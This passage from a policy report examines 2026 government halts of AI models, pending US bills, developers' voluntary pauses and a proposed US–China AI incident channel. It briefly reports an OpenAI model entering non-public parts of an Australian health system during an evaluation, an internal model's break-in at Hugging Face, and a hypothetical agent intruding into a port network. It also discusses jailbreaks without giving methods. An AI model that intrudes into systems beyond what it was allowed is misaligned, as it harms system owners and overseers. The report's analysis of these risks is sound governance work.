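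These tests are fairly strong evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. But they come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and the government has published no evidence to compare them with. Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the letter.

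Anthropic also objected more generally that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments". AISI's tests support this, since the institute had found far broader jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. A government that halts a model for a narrow jailbreak therefore needs to explain what made that case different.

### The order against the list

| Requirement | EU AI Act | China's Interim Measures | US order of 12 June |
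|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | A serious breach, or refusal to correct one | None given |
| Evidence | Written reasons, usually after an evaluation | Finding of a breach | None in the letter; Anthropic heard some verbally |
| Decision-maker | European Commission | Internet regulator and other authorities | Commerce Secretary |
| Scope | Supply of the model in the EU | Services to the public in mainland China | Foreign nationals everywhere |
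| Time limit | None | None | "Until further notice" |
| Appeal | EU courts | Administrative review and courts | Very limited |
| Conditions for lifting | None required in advance | Correction of the breach | A procedure for licence applications, but no published criteria |

The American order was clear about who had made the decision and whom it covered, but its scope didn't fit the danger. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and the order would have left every American user with access. In practice the halt was much broader than the text, and even people using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU lost its access days after Anthropic offered it. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and argued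 that Europe needed its own AI.

How the order could be appealed depends on which law the department used, and the government hasn't published the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Officials often use that act to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a certain customer, typically a buyer of chips in China, but nobody had used it this broadly before. The act exempts such decisions from the ordinary court review of government agencies, so Anthropic would probably have needed a constitutional argument to challenge the order.

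Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out a bad motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting the company. The treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, because it was on much better terms with the administration and still had to limit a release. But the cases differ, since OpenAI received a request rather than an order with criminal penalties, as Anthropic did. Published criteria would have helped the administration as well as Anthropic, since officials could have cited them.

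### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch on 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model in advance. A source told Axios that the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

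Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 went to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. A government that approves each customer has a much larger role than one that only receives a list. OpenAI got clearance for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began.

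This halt disrupted fewer products than Anthropic's because few customers had built anything on GPT-5.6, and it gave testers more time. It was even weaker legally. A request has no stated trigger or time limit, and a company can't appeal against something it has formally agreed to do. Altman wrote to OpenAI's employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

The Center for American Progress describes the whole arrangement as licensing without a law. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that nobody outside the government can tell. It points out that under secret rules, an administration could let one political party use a new model before an election and refuse the other, or hold back a company while its competitor went ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from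 the Office of Sen. Gillibrand, senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework that would still let the government "act quickly when genuine risks arise".

### The bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three bills that would give the government power to block dangerous models. Any that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

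The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers every item on the list. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", either for everyone or only for certain users or purposes.

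Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March. The Secretary needs only a preliminary judgement to do this, and the company gets advance notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too imminent. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show "adequate evidence". If it asks on 2 March, it gets a decision by 1 April, and the provisional order lapses a week later. Without a hearing, the order lapses on 15 April. To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal requires new findings. It must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them.

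An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and, normally, later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind any hosting company that knew about the order and helped the developer ignore it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison. Very large developers would have to hire licensed outside evaluators, who would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

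The bill is a great improvement on the June letter, but the June case exposes two weaknesses. First, a court could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The June halt lasted 18 days, so it could have begun and ended without ordinary court review. Second, the bill makes its procedure the only lawful way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future Secretary could avoid the words "catastrophic risk", cite laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, as Lutnick's letter did, and argue that export controls were still available.

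Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous release, and officials could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. The Secretary would get emergency powers to order a halt almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months.

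Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Proposal | Who can block a model | Ground | Position before any order |
|---|---|---|---|
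| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | The developer may release |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator in the Commerce Department | No approval | The developer must wait for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger | The model must meet government safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | The developer may release |

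The last column shows what happens when officials are slow or unsure. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays unreleased until somebody approves it, whereas under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, it stays in use until somebody acts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a blueprint for federal rules that is even more permissive. CAISI would have to evaluate each model but couldn't block it, and the developer could release it even if CAISI missed the evaluation deadline.

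Anthropic's draft also sets a higher bar than the company's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential*. That policy proposed giving governments legal authority to block deployments that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A model that could help a terrorist group build a weapon within a year poses a significant risk, but a judge might not call that risk imminent. Sources told the news outlet Punchbowl that Anthropic had also objected to an ongoing injunction power for the Commerce Department in a Senate proposal, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. After June, Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved, though it is also one of the companies the judge would be protecting.

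### Wrongful halts and late ones

A government that requires strong evidence will stop some models too late, and one that acts on weak evidence will stop some that were harmless. The same rule that tells an engineer when to pause a test can help here. Suppose a halt costs W, the danger would cause a loss of L if it is real, and the halt would prevent a share s of that loss. The halt is worth its cost if the probability p that the danger is real satisfies

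p > W / (s × L)

If a halt costs $20 million a day and would prevent a $5 billion loss, a seven-day halt is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 2.8%, and a 90-day halt when it is above 36%. Officials should therefore be able to order a short halt on fairly weak evidence, but need much better evidence to extend it. If an order has no end date, as with Lutnick's, it is impossible to work out how much evidence is enough.

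Anthropic's tests bear on the share s, because stopping one model prevents little if attackers can do the same thing with others. With s at 10%, even the seven-day halt requires a probability of 28%, and the 90-day halt would cost more than it could save.

American courts usually decide civil cases for the side that is more likely to be right. A judge who applied that standard under Anthropic's draft would refuse a halt for a danger with a 10% chance of being real, even though in the example that danger has an expected cost of $500 million and a week's halt costs $140 million. Requiring proof in court before any halt is too strict for the worst dangers, unless the law sets a lower standard of proof for short orders.

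Critics of quick halts reasonably object that officials who can stop a model on weak evidence may do so too often or for political reasons. Besides reducing sales, a halt deprives defenders of a tool they use. Researchers who find a jailbreak may hesitate to report it if the report could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people, and developers may share less information with the government.

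The English restaurant procedure addresses most of this by letting an official act at once and involving a court within days. Congress could adapt the FRONTIER Act by requiring a judge to review each provisional order within a week, in private if the evidence is secret. The judge would decide whether the evidence justified a short halt, and the stricter test would apply to the final order. Compensation for wrongful halts would also discourage careless ones, but it would need a cap, because the amount owed for a model with hundreds of millions of users could deter officials from ordering justified halts.

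Courts and officials also need an agreed way to measure danger. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the June jailbreak would have scored very low on the first measure. The scale could help officials describe evidence in the same terms. But a regulator should choose the score that justifies a halt, because the companies drafting the scale would be subject to halt orders.

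None of these powers alone would have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face. A licence for releases would not have covered an internal research model. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act can cover internal use, but the break-in may not have counted as a catastrophic risk. And no official could have halted tests that OpenAI didn't yet know had gone wrong.

### When developers stop themselves

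Developers know more about their models than any official does, and they can stop one without proving anything to a court. OpenAI needed no statute to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. Anthropic went further. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data.

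Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would use it to improve security and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Smaller-scale research continues. Only the SAFE AI Act, among bills in Congress, seems designed to control the pace of development in this way. An emergency order would be poorly suited to this purpose because there was no imminent danger.

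Anthropic's six-week delay may do little to slow the field as a whole while other companies continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about rivals and about what Anthropic's researchers do during the delay. Six weeks of security work might still protect Anthropic's own models by preventing a theft that no later order could reverse.

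A voluntary halt also lacks most of what a law would have to provide. The company chooses the trigger, judges the evidence and decides when to resume, and nobody outside can hold it to the original terms. OpenAI says in its published principles that it expects to pause development at some point to work with governments on serious safety problems, Transformer reported, but it doesn't specify there what would start or end the pause. In February 2026, nine months before it announced this delay, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause. Anthropic's two decisions suggest that a company may stop when its leaders think it wise, but that a promise made years in advance is poor evidence of whether they will.

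More than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers, including chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. As with testing, a rule for every developer would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone. Legislators could begin with precautions that a developer has already tried. If Anthropic's 14-day wait proves workable, for example, a law could require the same of every frontier developer, with an outside evaluator confirming that nobody used the model for research during the wait.

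## How governments warn each other and test together

A government can order a halt only within its jurisdiction, and AI incidents already cross borders. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australian officials had no say in how the American company ran its tests. They could only defend their own system and hope the company would warn them quickly if it noticed the intrusion first.

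One country's precautions can protect another only if both interpret test results the same way and warnings arrive in time to act on them. If a harmful AI system is running on servers abroad, the affected country's government also needs a contact there who will respond to a request to stop it.

### Testing together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has made the most progress on comparable results. In its first joint test, in November 2024, institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered academic knowledge, several languages, and the model's tendency to make up details that were not in a text it had been given, which are not the abilities that worry governments most. The institutes mainly wanted to find out whether their methods gave consistent results.

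Singapore's institute led a larger exercise on two open-weight models in 2025. The participants tested them in ten languages, including Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A language model and human reviewers both marked the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the reliability of the automated marking also varied.

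Unreliable marking can make an equally dangerous model look safer in one country than in another. If a share h of the answers is harmful, and the automated marker catches a share s of those but wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, it will report a harmful share of

h × s + (1 − h) × f

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Telugu. The marker catches 95% of the harmful English answers but only 60% of the harmful Telugu ones, and it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in both languages. The measured rates of harmful answers will be 10.4% for English and 6.9% for Telugu. An official in Hyderabad relying on these figures would wrongly conclude that the model is a third less harmful in Telugu, because the marker misses more of the harmful answers in that language.

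In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on hacking. Methods for testing agents were so new that the participants concentrated on how to run the tests and drew few conclusions about the models. In February 2026 the members agreed on practices for outside evaluators and on which questions about measurement were still open.

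Agreed practices help an official in Tokyo interpret a result from London, since scores depend heavily on the token budget. But the practices don't oblige anyone to share a result. The first two exercises used only open-weight models, whereas a single government usually gets results on an unreleased closed model through an agreement with the developer, and it may have promised to keep them confidential.

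The American institute helped lead the first exercise but was not listed as a participant in the next two. China has never been a member of the network. It has a rough counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together Chinese research organisations. Western institutes can test Chinese open-weight models without China's help, as the UK and US did with Kimi K3. Chinese evaluators would need an agreement between the two governments to test the best American models, because the weights are secret and the leading American developers don't offer their services in China.

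### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, without announcing any agreement. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two delegations discussed a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors", according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). They did not set up a formal dialogue at that point.

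On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's economic talks, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the US had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Bessent did not explain how the system would work. Four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of those trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

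The leaders then endorsed both ideas during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The official statements of 25 and 26 September agree on most points but not on the name of the technology:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | In November |
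| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American wording from a White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese wording. According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but Chinese officials continued to say "AI". Neither side defined an incident, and the difference in wording would matter if an American official later argued that an ordinary chatbot's failure was not an "SI incident".

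China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)), but the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The US has therefore accepted an exchange of warnings, but not that the exchange should lead to common rules.

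Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, and the Treasury released the prepared text. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Each country would also have a direct channel for promptly alerting the other to a serious incident involving its own models. He presented the plan as a way to reduce shared risks and misunderstandings while the countries continued to compete, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports.

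EconoTimes points out that China's published summary did not mention testing before release or human authority over decisions. Bessent was describing what his side expected to discuss, so his speech is good evidence that the American government wanted to compare testing methods, but weak evidence that China had agreed to do so.

### What happened in November

Neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place. As of 17 November, no date for it was public other than that of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen two days later. Officials may have held a round there, or privately on another day, but the public accounts of that meeting contain no decision on the incident channel or on testing.

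According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

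The next day, Bessent described a more specific result. He told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account includes only Xi's general remark about human control, and the governments have published no joint text. A promise about military decisions also doesn't establish which officials should contact each other when a company's AI agent breaks into a foreign network.

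The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. At the start of December, the channel was an agreement in principle with no published staff, threshold or procedure.

### What a usable warning would contain

Suppose an American developer finds at 2 p.m. in Washington that one of its agents has been inside a port operator's network in Ningbo for five hours. In Ningbo it is 3 a.m. the next day. The port's security staff have noticed the intrusion but assume it comes from the American military. If the US government told them only that "one of our companies has had a serious AI incident", the warning would be true, but they could not act on it.

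The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a better model. Article 5 lists what a country must tell its neighbours, and most items on the list have an AI equivalent.

| Nuclear warning | Equivalent for the port in Ningbo |
|---|---|
| Time, location and nature of the accident | When the agent entered, and which networks and addresses it has reached |
| Facility involved | Which company runs the agent, and whether anyone has copied the weights |
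| Cause and likely development | Whether a person ordered the intrusion, and whether it is still spreading |
| Amount and kind of radioactive material released | What the agent took, changed or left behind |
| Weather and monitoring results | Traces that will help the port to find other copies or stolen accounts |
| Protective measures taken or planned | What the company has stopped, and what it can't reach |

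The sender will not know all of this in the first hour. The convention therefore requires further information at suitable intervals, and AI warnings could be updated the same way. The first message might contain only the addresses, the time, the sender's belief that nobody ordered the intrusion, and a promise to call again in an hour. That would be enough for the port to disconnect the affected machines. The receiver doesn't need the model's weights, its design, or the instructions that led it to attack.

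Whoever sends a warning must be on duty, able to recognise the danger and authorised to report it. Bessent and He have handled the talks so far, and the Treasury has a relevant role because Trump's June order put it in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws. But a Treasury secretary can't be on duty around the clock. The US and the Soviet Union addressed this problem in 1988 by opening nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals, which exchange messages in agreed formats day and night. An AI version could connect technical duty officers, perhaps at the American cybersecurity agency and China's national computer emergency team. A second line would go to officials who could reassure a head of government.

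The second line matters because one side may mistake an accident for an attack. EconoTimes relays Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that China and the US lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical event. At the September summit, they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). In the Ningbo case, a message on the AI channel would be of little use if China's military commanders never heard about it.

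The receiver could then block the addresses, warn other ports, change passwords, save the logs for a joint investigation, and hold off on any retaliation until the sender had provided evidence. It could also ask whether Chinese companies had seen their own agents behave the same way. Asking them would help the sender too, which is a reason to answer a warning with more than an acknowledgement.

None of this can begin until the sender's government knows about the incident, and American developers often have no legal duty to report one. The US government might therefore learn of the break-in from the port.

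### Late warnings about reactors and epidemics

Governments wrote the nuclear convention because the Soviet Union was slow to disclose the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. Monitors at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected the fallout on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion. Negotiators finished the convention within five months. It requires a country to notify any state that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

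The convention sets no penalty for failing to give notice, and it requires notice only if a release may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another state. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that doesn't occur naturally. No country admitted to releasing it. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied any accident there. Because the amounts in Europe were too small to harm anyone, Russia could have argued that it owed no notice even if Mayak was the source. An AI rule limited to serious harm abroad would exclude near misses in the same way.

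The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, have a more practical trigger. Officials must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak if it meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, and other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. A few diseases, such as smallpox, are always notifiable. Officials can use this test before they know the cause, and the third criterion requires them to consider other countries from the start. A similar test for AI might cover whether an intrusion has reached foreign systems, whether the developer has lost control of the model, whether other models share the weakness, and whether a foreign government could mistake the intrusion for an attack.

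| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that could affect safety in another state | Two yeses out of four, or a listed disease | "Incidents", undefined |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | None published |
| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | WHO | The other government |
| Contact point | Open at all times | Open at all times | Not announced |
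| Tips from outsiders | No procedure for checking them | WHO can ask the country to verify them | No procedure announced |

The bottom row comes from experience with SARS, which appeared in southern China in November 2002. China did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003, after WHO had asked about rumours. The revised regulations allow WHO to collect information from other sources and ask a government to respond within 24 hours. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, on 31 December 2019, WHO staff in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. They requested verification the next day and received a reply on 3 January, later than the rules allow. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by 2 January, but no genome was public until a team in Shanghai released one on 11 January.

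So even a good rule didn't produce a prompt or complete warning, but WHO could at least ask about information it received from outside sources. A similar provision in an AI channel could let a victim's government send the traces of an attack abroad and ask whether any developer there recognised them.

Countries may also suffer for warning others. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. If a government reports an AI incident, its companies might lose foreign customers, or a rival might use the report to argue for banning their models. Under the health regulations, restrictions should be no stricter than necessary, but WHO can't overrule a government that ignores this. The US and China could at least promise not to sanction the company involved in an incident because of a warning,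 unless the company had acted deliberately.

### Asking another country to act

A warning lets the victim protect itself, but only people with access to the attacking machines can shut them down. If criminals run Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on rented servers in Virginia and attack a hospital in Chengdu, China needs American help even though the model is Chinese, because the company that owns the servers can shut down that copy in minutes and Moonshot can't.

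The request would have to identify the servers, describe the harm, include enough evidence to justify a halt, and specify what should happen to the logs. The host country would still decide for itself, because a government could invent an incident to disable a competitor or silence critics abroad. The host country would also need legal authority over the company, which the US government largely lacks for AI models. An American official could still call the server company and ask for a halt, and most companies would probably agree if the evidence was good.

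Police already make requests of this kind. Members of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, including the US but not China, keep contact points open day and night to help preserve electronic evidence. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their countries would respond to requests for help with malicious cyber activity coming from their territory, and agreed to create a hotline for problems with those requests. The high-level talks that supported this arrangement lapsed after 2017 as relations worsened. A channel that depends on regular meetings of senior politicians can disappear when the meetings stop, so an AI channel needs permanent staff and routine test messages.

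### Why governments hold back

A warning can reveal what a country's models can do or how to attack its systems. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argue that safety talks with China benefit Washington by giving it insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who see this argument could decide to share less.

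The danger is greatest with an unrepaired software flaw, because a precise description could help the receiver attack other users. American officials have particular reasons for caution, since a 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to report such flaws to the government within 48 hours. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. The sender can reduce the risk by passing on addresses and protective steps immediately and holding back the technical details until a repair is ready. But sometimes the only useful protective step reveals the flaw, and the sender has to decide whether sharing it is more dangerous than withholding it.

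The receiver may also disbelieve the warning. Let a be the probability, before any message arrives, that an intrusion is an accident. Let w be the chance that a country with a real accident would send this particular message, and m the chance that a country making a deliberate attack would send the same one as a cover story. After receiving the message, the probability of an accident is

a × w / (a × w + (1 − a) × m)

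Suppose an accident and an attack seem equally likely at first, and the sender would give the same warning 80% of the time after an accident (w) and 80% of the time after an attack (m). The warning then leaves the probability of an accident at 50%. An attacker would be much less willing to share logs, suspend the agent and identify other machines it has entered. If the sender does these things and m is therefore 10%, with w still at 80%, the probability of an accident rises to 89%. A fast warning is also evidence of an accident, because an attacker has little reason to alert a victim who hasn't noticed anything.

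A truthful warning is useless if nobody answers. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The lines existed, but Chinese leaders may have thought answering would weaken their position or commit them before they had agreed on a response. A technical duty officer could acknowledge a message about stolen passwords without committing anyone to a political position.

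That officer may not have the authority to do so. The people who understand an agent's logs often work several levels below those who can approve a message to a rival power, and each level adds delay. Governments could draw up a short list in advance of messages that a duty officer may send without approval, such as "these addresses are attacking you" or "we have stopped this system". Messages about motives, blame or military forces would go to a minister. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends much of the groundwork in Lim and Kok's article: designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. He thinks these can work between countries that don't trust each other, because they are based on shared vulnerabilities.

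Competition also affects the talks. In the weeks around the September agreement, the US accused Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting it announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips. Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks a notification system is easily achievable but doubts that the two sides will use it effectively. The plan gives companies no visible role, a serious omission because they hold nearly all the information. A developer might also fear that its own government would pass its secrets to a foreign one. The channel's rules should specify which details the government can send without the developer's consent.

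### Information before limits

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. He warns that distrust could hinder even that. There is a good case for starting there instead of with limits on what each country may build. To agree on a limit, both sides have to define the forbidden ability, measure it the same way and detect cheating, and the US and China can't yet do any of these together. Exchanging test formats would help with the first two. A failed exchange would also do less harm than a failed limit. If China sent nothing useful in return, the US would have given away a few documents, whereas a country that kept to a limit while its rival cheated could fall behind.

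The two governments could begin with an open-weight model. Both would run the same hacking tasks with the same budget and compare the results, as the international network did with Llama. If the scores differed, engineers could look for the reason without either side disclosing secrets. The governments might then hold a drill in which both duty desks handle an invented incident at a time neither has chosen. This would show how long it takes to reach someone who can make a decision.

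The Cold War offers some support for this order. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, agreed in 1971 to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents, and signed their first limits on missiles in 1972. But the accident agreement came out of the same negotiations as the missile limits, so the two governments were already discussing limits when they signed it. The American and Chinese governments have announced no such negotiations on AI, and Kratsios's statement suggests that the Trump administration doesn't want the dialogue to become a negotiation.

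Critics of the gradual approach can reasonably worry that governments will present an exchange of documents as progress while their companies train more dangerous models. The two governments could address this worry by publishing how many drills they have held and how long each side took to respond, which would reveal nothing about any model. Merely setting a date for the next meeting would do little to address it. Comparable tests would also let the governments negotiate a common threshold later, which they can hardly do while measuring the same model differently.

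## Why these three are treated as the common minimum

A government can test models, prepare for incidents and stop a dangerous system within its own borders without any agreement between Washington and Beijing. Several researchers build on this to argue that governments with little else in common can each adopt a few safety measures for their own reasons, and that many have already begun.

The most detailed version is Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a 90-page report by a think tank in Mumbai. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the report found that countries as different as the United States, China, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates are taking increasingly complementary approaches to AI's worst risks. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, and GCSP co-hosted the report's launch in July 2026, and GCSP also republished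 the Forbes commentary in support of it. Because these organisations worked together, their statements count as one source rather than three.

Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. To show that governments agree on testing, the commentary republished by GCSP cites the policy of G42, an Emirati company, and a framework that the Shanghai AI Lab wrote with Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Its American examples include a voluntary scheme and a draft bill. These examples show that similar ideas have spread widely, but a company's policy doesn't bind a government.

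The full argument, which also draws on other researchers, has five premises:

- Some harms from AI cross borders.
- Each measure benefits the country that adopts it, even if no other country does the same.
- A government can carry out each one at home, without a treaty.
- Governments can adopt them while disagreeing about values and about how fast AI should develop.
- Together they cover prevention, response and stopping.

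### The case for acting in parallel

The Strategic Foresight Group names four dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. According to the summary ICT4Peace published after the launch, these dangers are hard to contain within one country, so a regulatory failure in one country could harm all the others. There is direct evidence for hacking, since one of OpenAI's models entered an Australian government system in June. For the other three, the argument rests more on tests and on experience with epidemics and propaganda.

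The case for separate national measures depends on each country's self-interest as well as the risk of cross-border harm, because that risk alone could also support a treaty. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) starts from the same risk and concludes that the world needs a system centred on the United Nations.

This reasoning comes mainly from *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country keeps developing AI and reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Binding agreements would be a bonus, but the approach doesn't depend on them.

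Self-interest works better for some harms than for others. Suppose a measure costs a country C and prevents an expected loss of L worldwide, and a share h of that loss would fall on the country itself. On purely selfish grounds, the measure is worth paying for when

h × L > C

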